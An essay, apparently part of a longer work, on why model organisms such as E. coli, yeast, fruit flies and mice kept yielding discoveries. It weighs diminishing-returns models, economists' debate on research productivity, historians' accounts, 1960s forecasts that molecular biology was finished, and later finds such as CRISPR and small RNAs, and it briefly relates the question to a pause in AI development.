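# Why biological model organisms kept yielding discoveries for a century

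## What a model organism is and what it would mean to use one up

A model organism is a non-human species that many biologists study intensively because they expect what they learn to hold for other species too. Well-known examples are the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, baker's yeast, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the mouse. Biologists have studied each of these species for decades, and at least one for more than a century. They have sequenced the complete DNA of all four, yet they still publish findings that surprise their colleagues. This seems odd, because after thousands of specialists have studied a single species for that long, there should be little left to discover.

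Some biologists have thought the age of model organisms was ending. Davis (2004), in *The age of model organisms*, wrote that biologists were turning back to the variety of living things, and that the importance of model organisms was arguably fading. Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, listed many things that nobody knew about E. coli, the most closely studied organism on the planet. A species can be "used up" in one sense and not in another, so the two papers do not flatly contradict each other.

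### What turns a species into a model organism

Biologists experiment on many species that are not model organisms. In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh observed that for many problems there is some animal on which researchers can most conveniently study them. He used the tortoise for work on breathing because its windpipe divides high in the neck, which lets an experimenter examine each lung separately. Biologists did not go on to use the tortoise to study biology in general.

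In *What's so special about model organisms?*, the philosophers Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish model organisms from other organisms used in research by their *representational scope* and *representational target*. The scope is the range of other species to which researchers expect to extend their results, and the target is the set of phenomena they use the organism to study. When Marcello Malpighi examined frog lungs in the 1600s, his target was the structure and working of the lung, and his scope was the "higher" animals. A model organism is wide in both respects. Researchers expect the results to apply to many other species, usually including humans, and they study the whole organism, including its genetics, development, physiology, evolution and ecology.

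This wide scope rests on common descent. Ankeny and Leonelli explain in *Model Organisms* (2020) that all living things share an evolutionary history and therefore some of their genes and developmental machinery. They add that this only makes it reasonable to try extending a result to another species. Each case needs its own evidence to establish whether the result carries over.

Philosophers still argue about the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes several rival views. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie, for example, regard these organisms as well-chosen specimens from a larger population, not as models in the way that a set of equations is a model. Official lists do not settle the matter either. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) eventually recognized thirteen species, but its list omits *E. coli*, which is a model organism by any working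 definition and was included in the American plan for the Human Genome Project in 1990.

The mouse is a model organism, unlike the tortoise, largely because of what people have built around it. Each research community settles on standard strains, which breeders keep as uniform as possible so that experiments in different laboratories start from nearly the same organism. Biologists call the standard strain the "wild type", though it is a product of the laboratory. Stock centres keep the strains and send them to whoever asks. Databases such as FlyBase collect findings gene by gene, and *The Reference Genome Sequence of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Engel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2013) describes how the curators of the *Saccharomyces* Genome Database have maintained the yeast sequence. Researchers who use these shared resources are expected to contribute their own strains, data and methods. They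 also form recognizable groups, and Ankeny and Leonelli point out that biology has "worm people" and "mouse people" but no "pigeon people".

One such shared resource, the first complete yeast genome, took more than 600 researchers in over 90 laboratories about eight years and cost an estimated 30 to 40 million dollars, according to *Uncorking wine yeast genomics from grape to glass*, a history of yeast sequencing. Every yeast laboratory could then use it for free. Researchers who start working on yeast today can build on everything earlier researchers left behind, so each new experiment costs less than it would on an unfamiliar fungus.

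### Genes, mutants, screens and knockouts

Genetics supplied most of the methods that these communities share. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a product, usually a protein. The genome is all of an organism's DNA, and biologists measure its length in base pairs, the paired chemical letters that make up DNA. A mutant is an individual with a change in one or more genes.

In a mutant screen, researchers make many mutants at random, pick out those with an interesting change, and then look for the gene responsible. The yeast screen of Leland Hartwell and his colleagues, which Duronio, O'Farrell and colleagues (2017) describe in *Sophisticated lessons from simple organisms*, shows the steps. Hartwell wanted the genes that control how one cell becomes two. A cell with such a gene broken cannot multiply, so there would normally be nothing to study. His group got round this by looking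 for mutations that do harm only in the warm:

1. They treated yeast cells to cause random mutations and grew identical copies of each colony on two plates, one cool and one warm.
2. They noted the colonies that grew on the cool plate and failed on the warm one.
3. Under the microscope they kept those mutants whose cells had all stopped at the same stage of division, which in yeast is easy to see from the size of the bud on the mother cell.
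4. They recovered living cells of the same mutants from the cool plate. Normal genes could then be put back one at a time, and the gene that restored division in the warm was the one the mutation had damaged.

Screens are good at producing surprises because nobody has to guess beforehand which genes matter. Hartwell's group found nearly all the genes that control the cell division cycle.

In a gene knockout, the researcher instead starts from a known gene, deletes or disables it, and watches what goes wrong. Yeast researchers have libraries of strains with different genes deleted.

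An ortholog is the gene in another species that descends from the same ancestral gene. Sometimes two orthologs are similar enough that one can replace the other. Yeast has two versions of a gene called *ras*, and *Yeast Chronological Lifespan*, a review of research on ageing, reports that the human Ras gene can repair the defect in yeast cells that lack both. It also reports that 30 per cent or more of human disease genes have a yeast ortholog. A successful swap is good evidence that the two proteins can do the same job, but weaker evidence about the rest of the cell, because the human protein works alongside very different molecules in human cells.

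### The four species

The paediatrician Theodor Escherich found *E. coli* in the 1880s while studying the gut microbes of infants. The laboratory strain K-12 came in 1922 from a patient recovering from diphtheria, and Charles Clifton and Edward Tatum took it up as a model organism in the 1940s (Browning, Hobman and Busby, 2023, *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12*). Convenience had a lot to do with the choice of species. Harmless strains grow fast on many foods and live in practically everyone, so by the early twentieth century, as Blount notes, most teaching collections already had some. The genome of MG1655, a standard K-12 strain, has 4.6 million base pairs and about 4,300 protein-coding genes.

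People had baked and brewed with yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur discovered its role in alcoholic fermentation in 1857. Brewing then funded much of the early science. The Carlsberg brewery near Copenhagen set up a laboratory in 1875 to make its beer more consistent, and Øjvind Winge began crossing strains there in the 1930s to combine good brewing traits. *The fascinating and secret wild life of the budding yeast S. cerevisiae* treats this work as the start of yeast genetics. Yeast cells have a nucleus, like human cells and unlike bacteria, yet under good conditions they double in number every 90 to 100 minutes. They can also live with one set of chromosomes instead of two, so no second copy of a gene hides the effect of a mutation. *Chemical Genetics*, a review of drug screening in yeast, reports that the genome has about 12.1 million base pairs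 and roughly 6,000 genes. In 1996 it became the first genome of an organism with a cell nucleus to be completely sequenced.

Geneticists began using the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, in the first years of the twentieth century, and in 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan published his paper on a sex-linked trait in the fly. Later work on flies showed that chromosomes carry the genes. Flies breed quickly and in great numbers, and a trained observer can spot a mutant by a bristle or the shade of an eye. Researchers also developed "balancer" chromosomes, which let them keep a lethal mutation in a stock for years. Early on, they mostly compared *D. melanogaster* with its close relatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it became a stand-in for distant species only with the molecular biology of the 1950s. Its genome, published in 2000, has roughly 180 million base pairs.

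Mouse genetics dates from 1902. Researchers had used guinea pigs since the seventeenth century and had discovered vitamin C through work on them, but guinea pigs have long pregnancies and few young. As genetics grew more important, mice and rats displaced them. Ankeny and Leonelli suspect that habit also played a part, since many researchers chose mice because their institutions already kept them. The mouse is the only mammal of the four and by far the closest to humans. Its genome has about 2.7 billion base pairs, slightly fewer than the human genome, and a first draft of the sequence appeared in 2002.

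### What "still yielding" could mean

The weakest claim is that biologists keep finding new facts about the species. This is almost certainly true, and will probably stay true for as long as anyone looks. For example, one of the open questions on Blount's list is how many generations a wild strain of *E. coli* goes through in a year, and the answer for each strain would be a new fact. The number of new facts alone is therefore little help in judging whether a species is worth the money.

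A stronger claim is that work on the species keeps answering important general questions. Biologists first worked out the genetic code, and how cells copy and read their DNA, in *E. coli*. Nobody can discover the genetic code a second time, so a species keeps yielding in this sense only if somebody comes up with similarly important new questions that it can help answer.

A model organism's value also depends on transfer, meaning whether its results hold in other species. Researchers on the roundworm *C. elegans* identified the genes that make certain cells die on schedule during development, and others later found corresponding genes in humans. If humans had lacked those genes, the worm result would still have been true, but much less valuable. Results from a single species can transfer well on some questions and poorly on others. A mouse, for example, may be a good guide to how an embryo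 forms but a poor one to whether a drug will work.

The most demanding claim concerns yield per unit of effort, such as discoveries per laboratory-year. If the number of laboratories grows tenfold and the number of discoveries fivefold, the field appears to be booming even though each laboratory is finding, on average, half as much as before. Economists speak of diminishing returns when each additional unit of effort yields less than the last. A list of discoveries can't show diminishing returns because it leaves out the effort.

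Research on a model organism can yield new facts that don't transfer to other organisms. The standard *E. coli* K-12 strain, MG1655, has a mutation in the gene *rph* that disturbs the working of another gene, *pyrE*, and leaves the cells short of pyrimidines, which are building blocks of DNA and RNA. Browning and colleagues sequenced two older K-12 strains that a stock centre had labelled as wild type and found the same mutation in only one of them. A biologist who studies how MG1655 handles pyrimidines may therefore learn something new and correct that doesn't hold in another K-12 strain, let alone in a wild *E. coli* or a mouse.

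The problem is wider than one gene. K-12 strains can no longer establish themselves in the human gut, where *E. coli* lives. Alfred and Baldwin (2015) note more generally in *New opportunities at the wild frontier* that some model organisms are not very representative even of their own species.

### Why they might have lasted

New tools are the obvious candidate to explain why model organisms kept yielding discoveries. A microscope or a cheap way of reading DNA lets biologists see what was in the organism all along. If tools account for most discoveries, those discoveries should cluster in the years after each new tool arrives. Another possibility is that biologists kept bringing new questions to the same animal. The historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger has remarked that model organisms can outlive entire research programmes, which suggests that biologists exhaust a programme's questions before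 they exhaust the species.

Comparison between species could also explain many of the discoveries. A yeast gene that seemed unimportant becomes interesting when its human ortholog is linked to a disease, even though the yeast hasn't changed. Or the organisms may be so complicated that findings would continue even without new tools or questions. Ankeny and Leonelli describe laboratory organisms as largely mysterious products of evolution, despite all the breeding and engineering people have done on them.

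The least flattering explanation for the continued discoveries is that more money and more people went into the research. Ankeny and Leonelli note that model-organism research received large sums between the 1980s and the 2010s, with the Human Genome Project as the rallying point. If growth in effort explains the record, total discoveries should have risen while discoveries per unit of effort stayed flat or fell.

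These explanations overlap (cheap sequencing is a new tool that also made large-scale comparison possible), so the evidence is unlikely to single one out. The four species, *E. coli*, yeast, flies and mice, are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that lasted. The guinea pig lost its prominence, and the flour moth *Ephestia*, on which Alfred Kühn built a research programme in Germany, did not last as long as the fly. Anyone who looks only at these four will overestimate how long a typical organism keeps yielding discoveries.

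The question also matters to people who debate a research pause in artificial intelligence, during which developers would stop training more capable models and researchers would study the existing ones. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which no longer change once the model is frozen. A long pause would add much more to understanding if researchers could keep learning important things from a fixed object for decades than if they ran out of things to learn in a year or two. Why the organisms lasted matters as much as the fact that they did, because a pause would leave room for new tools and questions but would end the supply of more capable models to compare with the old ones, and money and people might not keep coming.

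## Why returns from one object should fall, and what could stop the fall

The theoretical argument that returns from one organism should fall assumes that there is a limited number of things to discover about it. Suppose biologists could make N discoveries about a species with their current methods, and each unit of effort finds the same fraction, k, of those that remain. After an amount of effort E, they will have made N(1 − e^(−kE)) discoveries, and the next unit of effort will yield about kN·e^(−kE) more. The total keeps rising, but each unit of effort yields less than the one before because fewer discoveries remain.

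If N = 1,000 findings and k = 0.01 per laboratory-year, one laboratory finds about 1 per cent of the remaining pool each year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows N for a real species.

| Laboratory-years worked | Findings made | Findings left | Yield of the next laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 632 | 368 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 865 | 135 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 950 | 50 | 0.5 |

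Suppose that after 100 laboratory-years somebody invents a microscope that brings another 1,500 findings within reach. The pool grows from 368 to 1,868, and the next laboratory-year yields 18.7 findings, nearly twice as many as the first. In this model, a species can keep yielding discoveries for a century if new tools keep arriving, but returns should fall between one tool and the next.

Suppose instead that no new tool arrives, but ten laboratories take up the species at the 100-year mark. Together they make about 35 findings in the next year, compared with about 10 for the single laboratory in its first year. But each makes only about 3.5, almost two thirds fewer than the first laboratory did.

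Rising effort can hide diminishing returns for decades. To keep output at 10 findings a year, the field needs two laboratories after 50 years, ten after 90 and a hundred after 99. Annual output stays flat throughout, so it doesn't show that the pool of findings is nearly exhausted.

Real findings also differ in difficulty. If half of the 1,000 are easy (k = 0.019) and half are hard (k = 0.001), the yield still starts at 10. After 100 laboratory-years it falls to 1.9 instead of 3.7, even though 527 findings remain instead of 368. A low yield is therefore weak evidence that little is left, because researchers may just have made most of the easy findings already.

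### Do ideas get harder to find?

Economists have looked for falling returns across whole industries. In many theories of economic growth, the long-run growth rate equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some measure of technology, such as the density of computer chips, by the number of researchers working on it. If the growth rate holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen.

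Their best-known case is computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but by the time of the paper it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As in the example of the ten laboratories, progress stayed steady while each person contributed less.

Their biomedical cases are closer to model organisms. They counted newly approved drugs and estimated the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, using publications and clinical trials to measure research effort. Here too they found falling productivity. But these outcomes depend on more than laboratory discoveries. Regulators affect how many drugs reach the market, and people live longer when they stop smoking.

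Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to measuring progress in doublings. It points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it's unsurprising that it takes more people than the first.

An essay published by the OECD illustrates the same dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008 the research effort stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That is growth of 1.5 per cent a year when yields are about 100 bushels per acre, but only 1 per cent when they are 150. Bloom and his co-authors would conclude from the falling growth rate that ideas had become harder to find. Their critics would disagree, because the same effort added as many bushels each year at the end of the period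 as at the beginning.

The fixed-pool model makes the stronger claim that the number of findings per laboratory-year falls, as in the example above, and not only the percentage by which each year adds to what biologists already know. A fly laboratory that made ten equally good findings every year for a century would show falling productivity by Bloom's measure but no exhaustion under the fixed-pool model. The number of findings seems the better measure of whether a species is used up, because the fly can be worth studying even if knowledge of it doesn't grow exponentially.

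*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding itself. It followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and measured the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth. Bloom and his co-authors had measured the two together. On average, patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. If that is right, slow growth is poor evidence of a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

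One objection is that firms now patent more trivial things. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* checked this by looking at high-quality patents, and found little evidence of a long-term decline common to all firms. Still, a patent is a legal claim that firms file partly for commercial reasons, so a steady supply of patents doesn't establish a steady supply of discoveries. Slow growth doesn't establish a shortage of discoveries either.

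*Draft for comment*, an essay written for readers outside academic economics, argues that even if Bloom and his co-authors are right that ideas are getting harder to find, that alone doesn't imply stagnation. The same is true in the worked example, as long as somebody pays for the extra laboratories. The economists' cases also involve objects that change. Engineers replace the chip every few years and breeders keep changing the corn, whereas a fly geneticist keeps working on the same species. The economic evidence makes it plausible that growing effort sustained the model organisms' record of discovery, but only evidence about the organisms themselves can show whether it did. Counts of how often papers report on a gene for the first time are much closer to that kind of evidence.

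### Kohler's breeder reactor

The fixed-pool model also assumes that research only takes findings out of the pool. The historian Robert Kohler thinks early work on the fly added more findings than it removed. In *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (1999), he compares the fly to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it burns.

The fuel was mutants, and the process that made them was genetic mapping, which Thomas Hunt Morgan's students Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges began in earnest in May 1912. When a fly makes eggs, paired chromosomes can swap segments, and two genes on the same chromosome may end up apart. The further apart they lie, the more often this happens. A geneticist who crosses flies carrying two mutations can therefore count the offspring in which the mutations have separated and work out the distance between the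 genes. The process then fed itself:

1. The estimate of distance grows more precise as the geneticist counts more flies. Many biologists still doubted that genes were real, so the group wanted very precise numbers and bred enormous numbers of flies.
2. Visible mutations turn up at a rate of perhaps a few per hundred thousand flies, so large experiments produced new mutants that nobody had been looking for.
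3. Each new mutant needed a place on the map, and finding that place took another large experiment.

Morgan complained in 1912 that he was "head over ears in my flies". About a decade later another fly geneticist, Charles Metz, feared he would be swamped within a month.

Kohler's best evidence comes from people who worked with the same fly but didn't find so many mutants. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies to produce mutants, but he only wanted to know whether inbreeding reduced their fertility, so he saved time by counting pupae and didn't inspect large numbers of adults. Before 1912, Morgan's own group sorted mutants by body part (eyes, bristles, body colour) and wrote a kind of formula for each one. Every new mutant forced them to revise the formulas for all the others, so a large supply of mutants was a nuisance. On a map, a new mutant simply filled a gap, so extra mutants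 became useful only with the mapping project.

The fixed-pool model can include this idea if each finding brings r new findings within reach. The yield after effort E is then kN·e^(−k(1−r)E), which falls with effort if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1. With the earlier numbers and r = 0.5, the yield after 100 laboratory-years is 6.1 instead of 3.7, and the species supplies 2,000 findings instead of 1,000 before it runs out. At r = 1 the yield stays at 10, and at r = 1.2 it rises to 12.2 after the same effort. Kohler's breeder reactor requires r to be greater than 1. It predicts that the yield per laboratory can hold steady or rise without any new tool from outside while the list of unsolved problems grows, which a fixed pool rules out.

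Kohler's evidence supports the growing list better than the steady yield. Letters from overwhelmed geneticists show that they had more work than they could manage, but not that mapping the thousandth mutant was as informative as mapping the tenth. Kohler writes that maps never fill up, and that the fly never stopped nearly drowning its researchers in fruitful work. But a fly has a finite number of genes, so r can't stay above 1 indefinitely if the question is only where each gene lies. The philosopher Marcel Weber, in *Of Flies and Elephants* (2005), also writes that the fly made "a spectacular comeback" in developmental biology in the 1970s, which implies an earlier decline. The chain reaction seems to have been real for mapping, but restarting it seems to have required different questions.

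### Rheinberger's experimental systems

Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's theory of experimental systems tries to explain where different questions come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks biologists begin by choosing a system to work with rather than a theory. The system includes "technical objects", which researchers understand well enough to rely on, such as instruments, standard food and well-characterized strains. It also includes the "epistemic thing", which they are trying to understand and can't yet fully describe. The technical objects keep the epistemic thing stable enough for experiments to produce meaningful results, but if they kept it completely stable, experiments could only demonstrate what everyone already knew.

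A model organism can be both an object of study and a research tool, so answering one question about it can make it possible to ask another. In 1910, Morgan was trying to explain why white eyes in flies were linked to sex. Once his group knew where the gene lay, they could use white eyes as a marker for locating other genes.

If the pool of possible findings is fixed, it is set before anybody starts work, and only a new method can extend it. Rheinberger's theory predicts instead that important discoveries will often answer questions nobody had when the work began, and that what researchers study in a species will keep changing. It also predicts that discoveries will run out if researchers impose too much control. Mouse research shows some sign of this. Some researchers now deliberately expose laboratory mice to microbes again because very clean, uniform mice can be poor guides to human medicine.

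The theory explains how a controlled experiment can still surprise the person running it, but its weakness is that it doesn't predict how often that will happen or for how long. If the fly lasted because its experimental system stayed open, and the flour moth *Ephestia* faded because its system closed, the theory fits both outcomes but would not have helped anyone forecast either. It is better read as an explanation of how a species could outlast its original questions than as a reason to expect that it will.

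### Why biologists stayed with so few species

Under the fixed-pool model, biologists should switch species as returns fall. A laboratory that can expect 3.7 findings a year from a heavily studied species should prefer an unstudied one that offers 10 a year. Yet Weber notes that most of the spectacular advances in experimental biology over the past hundred years came from a remarkably small number of organisms.

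Weber's explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that these organisms are instruments for finding causes. Researchers can tell what a changed gene does only if everything else stays the same. Wild flies vary too much for this. Kohler describes how hidden mutations and differences between local populations spoiled the early crosses, so flies of the same species from different places gave different results. Bridges spent about a decade assembling chromosomes from many stocks into a fly that gave consistent results. Anyone who switched to a new species had to start this work again.

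In the model, this means that past work raises k, the fraction of the remaining findings that a laboratory can make in a year. If a century of work on strains and techniques has tripled k from 0.01 to 0.03, a species with 368 findings left yields about 11 in the next laboratory-year, slightly more than it did at the start. An untouched species with 1,000 findings and a k of only 0.002 yields 2. A biologist therefore does better to stay with the old species, even though it has far fewer findings left. If Weber is right, biologists will bring new questions to old organisms, and the organisms with the best tools will go on attracting most of the work.

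Better instruments also empty a fixed pool faster. At a k of 0.01, researchers make half of a species' remaining findings every 69 laboratory-years, and at 0.03, every 23. So Weber's argument can explain why a few species led for so long, but not an endless supply of discoveries, unless something else, such as new questions, enlarges the pool.

The concentration on a few species is not strong evidence for Weber's explanation either, because habit would produce it too. A researcher who has spent twenty years learning to handle flies has good personal reasons to keep using them. But biologists did try other animals. Julian Huxley hoped that the shrimp *Gammarus* would become a British *Drosophila*, and Morgan's American opponents had similar hopes for flatworms. Kohler counts both among the failures, along with grasshoppers and fungus gnats. These attempts make habit alone a less convincing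 explanation, but we can't tell from them whether the animals were unsuitable or whether nobody put in the decade of work that Bridges gave to the fly.

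## E. coli: forecasts that it was finished, and what was found afterwards

Weber's argument implies that biologists should stay with an organism once good tools exist for studying it, but in the 1960s several leading *E. coli* researchers moved to worms, flies, fish and leeches. They and their colleagues had just worked out how cells copy genes and use them to make proteins, and they concluded that few important questions remained that *E. coli* could help answer. Their judgement can now be checked against about sixty years of later work on *E. coli*.

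### Brenner's forecast

Sydney Brenner, of the Medical Research Council's molecular biology laboratory in Cambridge, had helped to discover messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein. RNA is chemically similar to DNA. Much of the research in this period used phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Brenner explained in *Nature's Gift to Science* (2002) that a single phage leaves a visible clear spot in a layer of bacteria, so researchers could get a yes-or-no result for each particle and count enormous numbers of them.

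On 5 June 1963 Brenner wrote to Max Perutz, the head of the laboratory, about how it should expand. Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces most of the letter. Brenner thought that biologists had solved nearly all the "classical" problems of molecular biology or would solve them within a decade. So many biochemists were entering the field, he thought, that they were bound to work out the remaining chemical details of how cells copy DNA and read genes. He wanted to study how animals develop and how nervous systems work instead. He admitted that nobody had yet defined those problems clearly enough to know which experiments to do.

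In its formal proposal to the Medical Research Council that October, the laboratory made a forecast that is easier to test. It predicted that the field would probably produce no further discovery as important as messenger RNA, although working out the details of known mechanisms remained vital.

Neither document treats *E. coli* itself as finished. Brenner's letter describes bacterial mutants that grew at 37°C but not at 44°C, some of which failed at particular steps of cell division. He planned to expand this work, which was much like Hartwell's later yeast screen. He thought one set of questions was nearly answered, but he still found bacteria useful for another.

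He was less successful at judging which problems were dull. In 1987 he recalled that he and Francis Crick had decided against working on animal viruses, membranes and the structure of ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines), which he called "trivial problems". In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered, in animal viruses, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Work on ribosome structure won the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

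### Stent's argument

Gunther Stent, a phage researcher at Berkeley, went further in a 1968 *Science* article, "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", and a 1969 book, *The Coming of the Golden Age*. According to *Gunther S. Stent's centennial* (Hargittai, 2023), the book grew out of seven public lectures.

According to a pair of book reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent divided the history of his field into four periods. In the Classic period, the gene was an abstraction that nobody could connect to a molecule. In the Romantic period, some physicists wondered whether known physics and chemistry could explain the gene. The Dogmatic period began with the discovery of the double helix in 1953, and in it researchers worked out what genes are made of and how they act. Stent found the Academic period that followed respectable and dull.

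Stent argued that biology has a finite subject matter and therefore a limited number of deep questions. The deep question about heredity was how a molecule could store instructions, copy them and carry them out. By 1966 biologists had an answer in outline. The two strands of the double helix explained the copying, messenger RNA carried the instructions to the ribosome, and the genetic code related the letters of a gene to the parts of a protein. Stent expected later research to fill in details, though he thought the working of the human brain might be an exception.

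New facts about *E. coli* would therefore not refute Stent unless they changed the outline or answered an equally deep question.

Max Delbrück, who had led the phage group that Stent joined in 1948, called the book bold and important, and he thought Stent argued persuasively that progress must have an upper limit. His main objection was that Stent had exaggerated the romanticism of the early phage group. Delbrück didn't believe that anyone in it had really expected to discover new laws of physics.

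Richard Dickerson, a chemist who reviewed the book alongside him, was less convinced. He imagined an agricultural adviser in the Stone Age who measured progress by the number of newly domesticated species. Once people had domesticated wheat, goats and cattle, the adviser would have concluded that progress was nearly over, because he could not imagine writing or metalwork. Dickerson thought Stent might be making the same mistake. He also noticed that Stent expected chemistry and biology to end because their subject matter was finite, and physics to end because its subject matter was infinite.

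*The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) quotes a group of British experts who took a very different view in 1968, declaring that biology was as productive as physics had been in the first 25 years of the 20th century.

### Why people left

Masayasu Nomura, who studied how *E. coli* makes ribosomes, watched his colleagues leave *E. coli* for other organisms. In *Switching from Prokaryotic Molecular Biology to Eukaryotic Molecular Biology* (2009), he recalls a saying usually credited to Jacques Monod, that what is true for *E. coli* is also true for elephants. If so, ambitious biologists had little reason to check the same principles again in *E. coli*, and they looked for questions that bacteria could not help answer, such as how the cells of one body become different from each other. Seymour Benzer moved to flies, George Streisinger to zebrafish, Brenner to the roundworm and Stent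 to the leech. Nomura calls this an exodus and says many important problems in *E. coli* were still unsolved.

Nomura also eventually moved from *E. coli* to yeast. UCI News' *Renowned molecular biologist Masayasu Nomura* reports that he chose yeast because its cells work more like human cells and he wanted his research to be more useful to medicine. So a researcher could leave *E. coli* while believing it still had plenty to offer.

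In 1968 David Hogness decided to move from lambda, a phage that infects *E. coli*, to the fly because the lambda field was crowded. Most of his friends thought he was a bit crazy. He wrote about the move in a 1992 account, published in *Hogness at one hundred* (Kingsley and Talbot, 2025). Lambda has about 50,000 base pairs, and Hogness once calculated that there was one laboratory for every thousand of them. At that density, he pointed out, the human genome would need three million laboratories. He also felt there was little left to argue over, because everyone could see which experiments would answer most of the remaining questions.

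His calculation implies that about 50 laboratories were working on lambda. The *E. coli* genome is about 90 times as long, so crowding it equally would have taken some 4,600 laboratories. Lambda could be nearly exhausted while large parts of its host remained unexplored. Crowding isn't a reliable sign of exhaustion either. In 1992 Hogness was moving on again, this time because the success of research on the fly genes he had helped make accessible had drawn too many people into it.

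The people who left also came to depend on discoveries about bacteria and phages. Research in the 1960s on how bacteria stop phages from growing led to the discovery of enzymes that cut DNA at specific sequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Molecular Biology*, 2005). Biologists could then insert a piece of DNA from any species into a phage or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry) and have *E. coli* make many copies. By 1973 Hogness was trying to join fly DNA to lambda, the phage he had abandoned. Brenner writes that DNA cloning, together with sequencing, revolutionized his work on the worm.

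How bacteria resist phages must have looked like one of the details that Stent expected others to fill in. Research on it produced a tool that changed biology, and later led to another surprise.

### The repeats beside a gene

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing an *E. coli* gene called *iap* to learn about an enzyme. Next to the gene they found a sequence of 29 letters repeated five times. Between the copies were stretches of 32 letters, now called spacers, which all differed from each other. The group reported that they did not know what the repeats were for.

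The explanation came largely from other species. Francisco Mojica in Spain found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes in the early 1990s and later in many others. In 2005 his group and two others compared the spacers with databases of known DNA. Some matched phages and plasmids. One spacer from an *E. coli* strain matched a phage called P1, and that strain was resistant to P1. These matches suggested that the spacers were a record of past infections.

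Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and their colleagues tested this in 2007 in *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yogurt. They infected it with phages and found that the survivors had copied pieces of phage DNA into their genomes as new spacers. When the researchers added a matching spacer, the bacteria became resistant, and when they removed it, the resistance disappeared. A year later Stan Brouns, John van der Oost and their colleagues returned to *E. coli* and worked out part of the mechanism. The cell copies the repeats and spacers into RNA and cuts the RNA into short pieces, each of which guides a group of proteins to the matching phage DNA.

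The repeats, now called CRISPR, are part of a defence that lets bacteria acquire immunity to a particular virus and pass it to their descendants. Biologists had not expected this, and it is a general discovery about how living things can work, apart from its later use in gene editing. They found the repeats by sequencing and explained them by comparing species. *E. coli* K-12 would have been a poor place to find the answer because its CRISPR defence is switched off under ordinary laboratory conditions, so a researcher who infected it and looked for new spacers would probably have seen none.

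### Small RNAs and small proteins

In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how *E. coli* controls its genes. In their model a regulatory gene makes a repressor that can block other genes. They thought the repressor might be RNA, but by the end of 1966 researchers had shown that the best-studied one was a protein. Biologists then mostly looked for regulatory proteins. In 1984 Masayori Inouye's group described a short *E. coli* RNA that pairs with one messenger RNA and stops the cell from using it, but for years biologists knew of only a handful of similar cases.

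The complete genome sequence, published in 1997, made a systematic search possible. In 2001 three groups searched the DNA between known genes, where they would once have expected little except control sites. Gisela Storz, Susan Gottesman and their colleagues looked for stretches that were nearly identical in *E. coli* and related bacteria, since useful DNA tends to change slowly. They then checked which of those stretches *E. coli* copied into RNA, and confirmed 17 new small RNAs. Many such RNAs turned out to pair with messenger RNAs, raising or lowering the amount of protein the cell makes.

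This discovery added a layer of control to Jacob and Monod's account but left the basic route from DNA through RNA to protein intact. Regulation by RNA proved to be common in animals as well.

Small proteins had escaped notice because the people who catalogued *E. coli* genes mostly ignored very short candidates, which can easily arise by chance. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, and 3 of the 64 possible groups mean "stop". If all 64 were equally likely, a random run of 300 groups would have a (61/64)³⁰⁰ chance of containing no stop, or less than one in a million, so a run that long without a stop is almost certainly a gene. But a random run of 50 has about a 9 per cent chance, so a genome contains many short stretches that look like genes and aren't.

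In 2008 Matthew Hemm, Storz and their colleagues looked for short candidate genes that related bacteria shared and that had a suitable site for a ribosome to bind. They tagged each one in living cells to detect any protein it made, and confirmed 18 new proteins of 50 or fewer amino acids. Storz's group later searched more directly, using antibiotics to trap ribosomes at the start of genes and then sequencing the RNA those ribosomes covered. In 2019 they reported testing 41 candidates and detecting protein from 38.

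Some of these proteins matter to the cell. AcrZ, which has 49 amino acids, attaches to a pump that expels antibiotics, and cells without it are more sensitive to some of those drugs. Still, most of this work just adds to the list of known *E. coli* proteins. Gene catalogues of other species probably miss small proteins too.

### Retrons

In 1984 biologists found a strange molecule, part DNA and part RNA, in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. By 1989 they had found similar molecules in some *E. coli* strains, together with the gene for the enzyme that makes them, a reverse transcriptase. Temin and Baltimore had discovered this kind of enzyme in animal viruses, and few people had expected to find one in bacteria. Biologists named the whole unit a retron. For about thirty years they understood how retrons make the molecule but not what it does for the cell.

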